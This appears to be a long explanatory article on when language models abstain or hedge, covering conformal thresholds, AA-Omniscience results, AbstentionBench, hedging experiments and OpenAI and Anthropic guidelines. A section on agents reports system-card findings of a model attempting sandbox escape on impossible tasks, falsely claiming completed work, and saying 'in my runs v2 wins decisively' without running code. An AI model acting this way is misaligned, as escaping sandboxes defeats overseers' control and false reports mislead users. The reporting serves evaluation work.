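A few lines of code can compare a confidence score with a threshold, so the model doesn't have to. Wang and colleagues applied the L/(1 + L) rule to the confidence their models had already stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. None of the ten scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was much too high. Its expected calibration error was between 0.47 and 0.85, so many wrong answers still passed the threshold.

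A threshold picked by hand has a related weakness. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models listed the information each question required, rated their confidence in each item, and answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. When they had to answer every question after reasoning about it, they got 13.1% wrong. Thresholds of 50%, 80% and 90% reduced this to 10.9%, 10.5% and 8.9% respectively.

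At the 90% setting, the models still answered 88% of the questions, though Şenol counted about two thirds of the abstentions as lost value rather than avoided errors. A developer cannot tell from the settings what error rate to expect, and has to test the system on questions with known answers to find out.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled questions

Conformal methods turn such a test into a guarantee. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the original version, conformal prediction, to produce sets of answers that include the right one with a chosen probability. Related methods limit how often a system is wrong when it gives a single answer or declines. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe one called CIC, for which *COIN* (2025) had set out much the same procedure:

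1. Collect a calibration set, which is a sample of questions like those the system will face, with known answers. Run the model on them, record its confidence in each answer and mark the answer right or wrong.
2. For each of several thresholds chosen in advance, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, to allow for luck in the sample.
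4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, report that the system cannot meet the target.

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong, and accepts a 5% risk that the procedure picks a threshold that fails to achieve this. There are five candidate thresholds, so each bound gets a fifth of that risk, γ = 1%. If w of the n answers above a threshold are wrong, the bound is the error rate R at which w or fewer errors would occur with probability γ:

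Σᵢ C(n, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summing from i = 0 to w

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are wrong. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For an invented calibration set of 500 questions, the results might be:

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Error rate in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 8.1% |
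| 90% | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 300 | 16 | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 400 | 34 | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| None | 500 | 75 | 15.0% | 19.1% |

The developer should choose 80%, the lowest threshold with a bound under 10%. The system will then answer about 60% of questions like these. At 70%, the error rate in the sample is also under 10%, but a system with a true error rate as high as 12.3% could have produced that result by luck.

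Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound:

bound = w/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

It is easier to calculate but usually leaves a wider margin. In the example, it gives 14.1% for the 80% threshold and more than 10% for all the others, so the developer would have to conclude that the target could not be met.

The confidence scores do not need to be calibrated for any of this, because the method uses them only to rank the answers.

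### What the guarantee covers

If the developer repeated the procedure with many calibration sets, at least 95% of them would lead either to a threshold with a true error rate of 10% or less, or to no threshold at all. This holds for any model and confidence score, as long as the model stays the same and new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The developer therefore needs to recalibrate after updating the model.

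The guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to any single answer. The 16 errors at the 80% threshold, for example, could be 4 in 200 answers about geography and 12 in 100 answers about drug doses. The overall error rate would be 5.3%, but a nurse asking about doses would get a wrong answer 12% of the time. A hospital would need a separate calibration set for dose questions.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer marks the answers. For open-ended trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer. A sentence with the wrong year could pass such a test, and it would then not count as an error under the guarantee.

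Some conformal methods make a weaker promise about a different quantity. They limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, declined ones included. With N calibration questions and a target α, the usual rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

(w + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for an error on the next question. In the example, the 70% threshold gives 35/501, or 7.0%, so it meets a 10% target that it failed before. But a system that declined 95 of every 100 questions and got the other five wrong would also meet that target. A user who wants to know how much to trust an answer therefore needs the first kind of guarantee.

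The rule also limits only the average risk over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose true risk is above the target without violating such a guarantee.

### What a weak confidence signal costs

Even a perfect confidence signal would have to decline some questions to meet a strict target. If a system gets a share μ of all questions wrong, and the target for the answers it gives is a lower share α, it must decline at least

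(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, according to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). In the example, μ is 15% and α is 10%, so the minimum is 5.6%, or 28 of the 500 questions, all of which the system would have got wrong. The 80% threshold declines 200. Part of the difference comes from the small calibration set. With much more data and the same error rates, the 70% threshold would pass, and the system would decline only 100. The remaining difference comes mainly from the confidence signal, which also gives low scores to right answers and high scores to wrong ones.

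Dong and Shinnou measured this loss on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the signal and randomly split each set of questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives results with the Clopper–Pearson bound for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Coverage is averaged over the splits that produced a threshold.

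| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Coverage, 10% target | Coverage, 5% target | Divisions with no threshold, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 87% | 66% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 62% | 18% | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 61% | 39% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 13% | 4% | 86 |

Llama made more errors overall than the small Qwen model, but at the 5% target it could answer more than twice as many questions. Its most confident answers must have contained fewer errors, so its signal was more useful when the target was strict. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that answer questions about images. Two confidence scores both kept errors within the guaranteed limit, but models using one of them declined to answer far more often.

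With the 10% target, the average error rate on the test questions was between 7% and 9% for all seven models. With the 5% target, the average exceeded the target in only two cases, both for Vicuna models that seldom got a threshold. In the few divisions that produced one, the average error rate was 5.5% for the larger model on CommonsenseQA and 5.7% for the smaller one on trivia. With models this weak, a threshold passes mainly when the calibration half happens to contain few errors.

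The experiments were also less strict than the theorem. The theorem divides the accepted risk among thresholds fixed in advance, as in the worked example. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every confidence score in the calibration set as a threshold and allowed the full risk for each one. They justify this by noting that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold, but their proof does not cover this procedure.

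### When the questions change

Earlier experiments on domain shift showed that confidence can become misleading on unfamiliar questions, and a conformal guarantee also stops holding when the questions change. For methods that count wrong answers as a share of all questions, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the average risk can exceed the target by no more than the largest difference, at any threshold, between that share on the new questions and on the old ones. A developer usually can't calculate this difference without labelling a sample of the new questions, and that sample would be enough to recalibrate the method.

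*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports 16 cases in which researchers set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of these cases. Methods that adjust the threshold as results come in missed it just as often.

Moon found that when a model is calibrated on one kind of question and tested on another, the effect depends on which kind supplies the labels. Moon used labelled questions to convert P(True), a model's own probability that its answer is correct, into a calibrated confidence, and the model answered only when this was above the stated threshold. When the labels came from the test questions, the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With labels from ordinary trivia and test questions from PopQA, they answered 29%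 at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if they had declined everything. With labels from PopQA and test questions from ordinary trivia, the models declined too often, which loses correct answers but does less harm when errors are heavily penalised.

A new calibration set does not have to be large. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Moon found that a 75% threshold based on 100 labelled questions scored worse than always declining. A threshold based on 200 scored better, and using all 2,540 raised the score only a little more.

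## How often current models admit ignorance

Many of the models in these experiments were small, and some are now more than a year old. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes regularly updated results for the leading models of late 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test that counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version. An automated agent built on a language model wrote its questions from academic and industry sources.

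According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Every question has an answer, so a model that declines to answer is admitting a gap in its own knowledge.

Besides accuracy, the company reports the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the hallucination rate:

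hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. These changes cut the total from 6,000 to 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

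### The most accurate model and the most cautious ones

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. The difference between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is about 12/21, or 57%.

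It got about 12 out of every 91 questions that it answered in full wrong, so the error rate among those answers was 13%, not 57%.

At the next two reasoning settings, Fable 5.2 had accuracies of 78% and 77% and net scores of 65 and 64. More reasoning produced a few more right answers, but the hallucination rate stayed roughly the same.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%, so each answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly. Each must also have answered fewer than two thirds of the questions correctly, because a higher accuracy with so few errors would have put its net score among the top three.

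Which kind of model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that has the same 4% hallucination rate as the two Gemini models and gets half the questions right:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Invented cautious model | 50% | 2% | 48% | 50 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

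The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds 2.9. Fable 5.2 would be much more useful for a quiz or a first draft, but the cautious model would be better for drug doses that nobody will check, even though it leaves almost half the questions unanswered.

These scores hold only if neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes, but stating a penalty in the prompt can make some models more cautious. A developer could also withhold Fable 5.2's least confident answers. How much that would help depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AA-Omniscience does not measure. A model can have a low hallucination rate because it is good at telling when it is right, or because it answers only when it is very confident.

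### What the hallucination rate leaves out

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it cannot store many obscure facts. If it got 5% of the questions right, it would get 8% of the other 95% wrong, or 7.6% of all the questions. About 60% of its full answers would then be wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2, which has a hallucination rate seven times as high.

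The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would make the same number of errors. But the share of questions it did not answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. In this example, Fable 5.2 would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for its hallucination rate, so learning new facts would lower its index score by 0.04 points. The net score does not have this problem, since each additional right answer raises it by the same amount.

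### Knowing more or declining more

The first results, in November 2025, were much worse. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, only slightly above zero, and a hallucination rate of 48%. These figures imply that it got roughly a third of the questions right and a third wrong, and declined most of the rest.

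A year later, Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly. It improved even though version 1.1 of the test has fewer easy questions. But its hallucination rate is no lower than Claude 4.1 Opus's. It makes far fewer errors mainly because it has far more knowledge, and it declines fewer questions.

*Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series. The model ranked first for both accuracy and the balance of right and wrong answers, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one.

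In the first results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most accurate models, but its hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate at a little under 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 80% or more of the questions it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figure is about 4%. The change in the questions is very unlikely to explain such a large drop, so Google's newer models must decline to answer much more often. The test results do not show what Google changed in their training.

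Overall scores can also hide differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital or law firm would need to check the results for its own field.

### What Anthropic reports about its models

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results from the public part of AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but above all other Claude models. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong answers.

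A net score of 57 can come from different mixtures of caution and knowledge. At one extreme, a model gets 57% of questions right and declines the rest. At the other, it answers every question and gets 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic's breakdown into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is useful because readers can't tell these cases apart from the net score alone.

Since the two models' net scores are nearly equal, Mythos 5.1 must have gained about one right answer for each additional wrong one. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. Anthropic says the small difference in net score is within the margin of error. That margin would be 4 to 7 points either way on the 600 questions that were public at the time.

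A model's willingness to decline can depend heavily on the kind of question, so a rate from one test may not apply to another. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's results on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test from Google. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model was unsure about 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, which leaves about a third right. By AA-Omniscience's definition, this is a hallucination rate of about 18%.

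### Questions that nobody could answer

A model could do well on AA-Omniscience and still fail to notice that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact or not make clear what the user wants. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't say what it weighs.

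To test reasoning as well as knowledge, Kirichenko and colleagues chose problems from three collections of mathematics and science questions. Each problem gave some background before the final question, and they made a copy of it without the background. A model should answer the original and point out that the copy lacks information.

The study defined abstention broadly, to include saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty and answering only the answerable part of a question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply qualified. It agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores may not be meaningful.

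The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for unnecessary abstentions and found them generally uncommon.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was consistently ahead. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 had about the same average recall with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion, although larger models usually contain much more knowledge. That extra knowledge does not help when the question leaves out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight.

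### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 came from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even on mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made it up and gave a definite answer.

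When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit for the model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more of the answerable problems right. But its recall, the share of unanswerable problems it declined to answer, did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning often expressed doubt that did not appear in the final answer, so the judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read both. The models also expressed doubt about questions they could answer, which limited its use for detecting unanswerable ones. For example, s1.1's developers made it write "Wait" and check its work again, whether or not anything was wrong.

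Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers may be one reason models fail to admit ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies and people's preferences made the models abstain more often in most situations, though not on questions that lacked a necessary fact. The final stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, made them abstain less often.

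This fits the argument that accuracy scores encourage guessing, but the evidence is limited. Tülu 3 was the only series in which the researchers could isolate that stage. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 learned by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, so the cause in their case may have been training examples that nearly always ended in an answer.

Both kinds of model abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to abstain, without making many more unnecessary abstentions. The models therefore had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions but did not use it by default. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that an instruction can give a model the ability to reason about missing information.

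All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. The results are good evidence that better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at abstaining, but they do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 answer such questions.

### Stated confidence on very hard questions

In some tests, models must state their confidence as well as their answer. Under the official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, they give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, so evaluators can calculate the calibration error. As Wang and colleagues found in their experiment, this error can be very large.

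A model's calibration error on this exam can fall without the model getting better at recognising its mistakes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 10% of the questions right, its calibration error is 0.80. If a later version gets 70% right and still states 90% confidence, the error falls to 0.20, but the stated confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As models become more accurate, evaluators therefore need to report the AUROC, or another measure of discrimination, alongside the calibration error.

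Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. It keeps the official prompt, which requires every model to state its confidence. But the published scores count only right answers, so a wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores the same as one given with 100%.

### Chatbots asked the same question every day

Unlike most test questions, many questions from the public don't have one short answer that stays the same. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an experiment with more ordinary questions, in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

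Full Fact's staff assessed the replies by hand. They checked whether the replies were accurate, up to date, consistent and balanced, and whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty and named good sources.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, and others gave only one rule where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot that does not know where the user lives should ask or list the differences.

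In a few clear cases, chatbots also gave inconsistent answers on different days. An ordinary user would find this hard to notice, because someone who asks only on Sunday does not see Monday's answer. Semantic entropy could detect this kind of variation, but not an outdated rule that a chatbot repeats every day.

The experiment used only 22 questions, so it cannot give a reliable error rate for chatbots in general. Its strength is that people checked full replies over many weeks, including for omissions that an automatic comparison with a short reference answer would miss.

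### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. If it can't find a file it needs or doesn't understand the request, it may need to stop or ask, because a guess early in the task can affect everything that follows.

Some tests let agents abandon a task. In AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built around realistic business projects, an agent has up to 500 turns per task. It can call one tool to submit its work or another to abandon the task and give a reason. The instructions allow the agent to use the second tool if the task is impossible, for instance because required inputs are missing, but add, "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

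The agent cannot ask the user anything, so if a detail is unclear, it has to make an assumption and record it in its summary. The overall score combines the quality of the analysis, the presentation and the share of specific requirements that the work meets. It does not separately measure whether agents abandoned the right tasks or reported the assumptions that mattered.

In other tests, stopping earns no more than failing:

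- AutomationBench-AA tests office tasks such as updating customer records. An agent scores zero if it breaks a rule that protects existing data or settings, and otherwise receives credit for the share of the objectives it completes. An agent that stops before completing any also scores zero.
- Harvey LAB-AA tests legal work. A document with a serious hallucination scores zero even if it meets every other requirement. This gives the agent a reason to leave out a doubtful claim, but submitting nothing would also score zero.

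In both tests, an agent that attempts a task and fails therefore scores no worse than one that declines it, just as a chatbot loses nothing by guessing in an ordinary accuracy test. Artificial Analysis argued in 2025 that this can be reasonable for some work. It wrote that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful when writing a new feature for a program. This argument is strongest when a test or a person will catch the failure, and much weaker when the agent reports success and nobody checks.

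Anthropic looked for such false reports in about 4,100 simulated investigations of Mythos 5.1. Another model created the situations, and a model also judged the results. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier Claude models, and it also misrepresented the contents of files and messages less often.

Impossible tasks remained a problem. Anthropic gave the models some tasks that they could complete only by breaking out of the sandbox, the isolated computer environment they worked in. Mythos 5.1 tried to break out when given such tasks but did not succeed. It tried about as often as Claude Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the areas its audit does not yet cover well.

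In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It could not run code in that conversation, yet it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity at those words into ordinary language. According to the translation, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

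Such descriptions come from another trained model and may be inaccurate. If this one was right, the model had the information it needed to admit that it had not tested the strategies. The user saw only what looked like an ordinary test result. Similarly, the models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment often had a warning signal that they did not act on.

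## What people do with an AI's doubts

A model's doubts are useful only if the user learns of them and acts differently, for example by checking a source. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them answers with and without hedges (phrases that express doubt).

### Adding "I'm not sure, but..." to an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. All the participants could search the internet, and most also saw a reply to each question from an invented search engine. Kim and colleagues took the replies almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose the questions so that exactly half the replies were wrong.

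In one group, every reply began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half the replies began with a hedge instead, either a first-person one ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which replies were wrong.

| Group | People | Gave the system's answer | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
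|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No replies | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges raised the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. People who saw no replies did slightly better than those who saw first-person hedges, and took less time per question. Nearly all of the people without replies searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw replies without hedges. Few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong half the time, so these results do not show that people are generally better off without one.

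The hedges worked mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong answers, but many still accepted them. People who saw no hedges repeated the system's answer to 67% of the questions it got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers repeated 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of those that had one.

The results also allow a rough comparison between hedging and declining to answer, if the group with no replies stands in for people whose chatbot said "I don't know". The first two rows below come from the group with first-person hedges:

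| What people saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, a hedged answer leaves 89.2p + 52.0(1 − p) per cent of people with the correct answer. The same calculation for the other rows shows that people do best with no answer when p is below about 53%, a hedged answer when it is between about 53% and 74%, and a plain answer above that. These thresholds are very approximate, because they rest on eight questions and an exploratory analysis, and because people who had just read "I don't know" might not search as carefully as people who never had an assistant. Still, they show why it can make sense for a chatbot to use all three kinds of reply.

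### What readers can tell from an explanation

When a reply contains no hedge, readers have to judge it by how convincing it seems. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they do this. They showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to the participants. The table gives the AUROC for each:

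| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they didn't get most of the information in the model's confidence. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which lowered accuracy to between 50% and 63%. People used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy, so the overestimate may be smaller in everyday use.

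In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length of the explanation, from a bare statement of about nine words to a typical length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them judge which answers were right. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

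Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its confidence was low. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation using existing responses, so nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence.

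Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make the answers they chose in the multiple-choice tests more accurate. Most had no expert knowledge of the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they rejected. Kim's participants, unlike these, could search for a better answer, which probably explains why hedges improved their results.

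### Why people read the same hedge differently

The exact words of a hedge matter a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it began with different phrases:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
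| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses to each phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. But people almost always agreed about the phrases at either end, while "I'm pretty sure" divided them almost equally.

People attach different probabilities to the same words. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an invasion. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

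Two readers can also agree on the probability and still act differently. If both take "pretty sure" to mean 75%, one settling a bet between friends may accept the answer, while one choosing a medicine should check it. By the L/(1 + L) rule, 75% is enough only if the harm from an error is at most three times the benefit of a right answer. Readers could therefore be divided over "I'm pretty sure" because they disagree about what the phrase means or about how much a mistake would matter.

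The text around a hedge also affects how people interpret it. Hardly anyone in the trivia study relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", yet Kim's participants gave the system's answer 73% of the time after a first-person hedge. In Kim's experiment, the hedge came before a full explanation with links to sources, which may have made the answer seem more reliable than the hedge suggested. Depending on the rest of the reply, readers may ignore "I'm not sure" or discard a good answer because of it. This is a practical problem because the phrase was by far the most common expression of doubt that Zhou and colleagues found in chatbot output.

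People also disagree about why a chatbot hedges. When Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was avoiding legal responsibility or trying to appear more human. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal precaution has little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other. People were more likely to blame the system's own limits when the hedge was in the first person (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal wording), which may be why first-person hedges had more effect on what they did.

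Percentages avoid some of this ambiguity, and Watson's answer panel showed them to television viewers. But Kim and colleagues note that people often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty, and that many prefer words. Combining the two may work better than either alone. David Budescu and colleagues tested this in a 24-country study, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014, using sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. Readers took phrases such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding the numerical range brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning. A chatbot could write "probably (about 70%)", but this would help only if the 70% is accurate. Models' stated percentages are often too high, and a precise figure could make an overconfident answer more persuasive.

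### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. It ranked the possible results of answering a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In this ranking, a hedge makes a right answer less valuable and a wrong one less harmful, as it did in Kim's experiment. OpenAI did not say how large the differences between the results were, although they determine how sure a model should be before it answers at all or answers without a hedge.

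OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) takes a similar approach to a user who gets dizzy when standing up quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved reply says that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical reason, lists some common causes, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is frequent or severe. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules, even though it names the same condition, because it presents a likely explanation as a diagnosis. OpenAI also mentions ChatGPT's general reminder to check important facts. Like a system that always reports 70% confidence, this reminder is the same for every answer, so it can't help a user decide which ones to check.

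The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

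Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The document includes calibration in its definition of honesty. It asks Claude to acknowledge when it is unsure or does not know, and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". By this standard, an unnecessary hedge is as much a fault as unjustified certainty. The document also rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if the aim is to avoid controversy or placate someone, and states that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

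The two companies' standards can differ on a single answer, such as when a model is 60% sure, hedges, and turns out to be right. A confident reply would have ranked higher under OpenAI's 2024 ranking, but the hedge was correct under Anthropic's constitution because it matched the model's confidence when it replied. Over many answers, the two standards could lead to the same behaviour if the penalties for wrong answers were large enough that bluffing didn't improve a model's overall score.

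Both documents describe how the models are meant to behave, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Tests such as those in Anthropic's system cards are better evidence of how the models actually behave.

### Would people abandon a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

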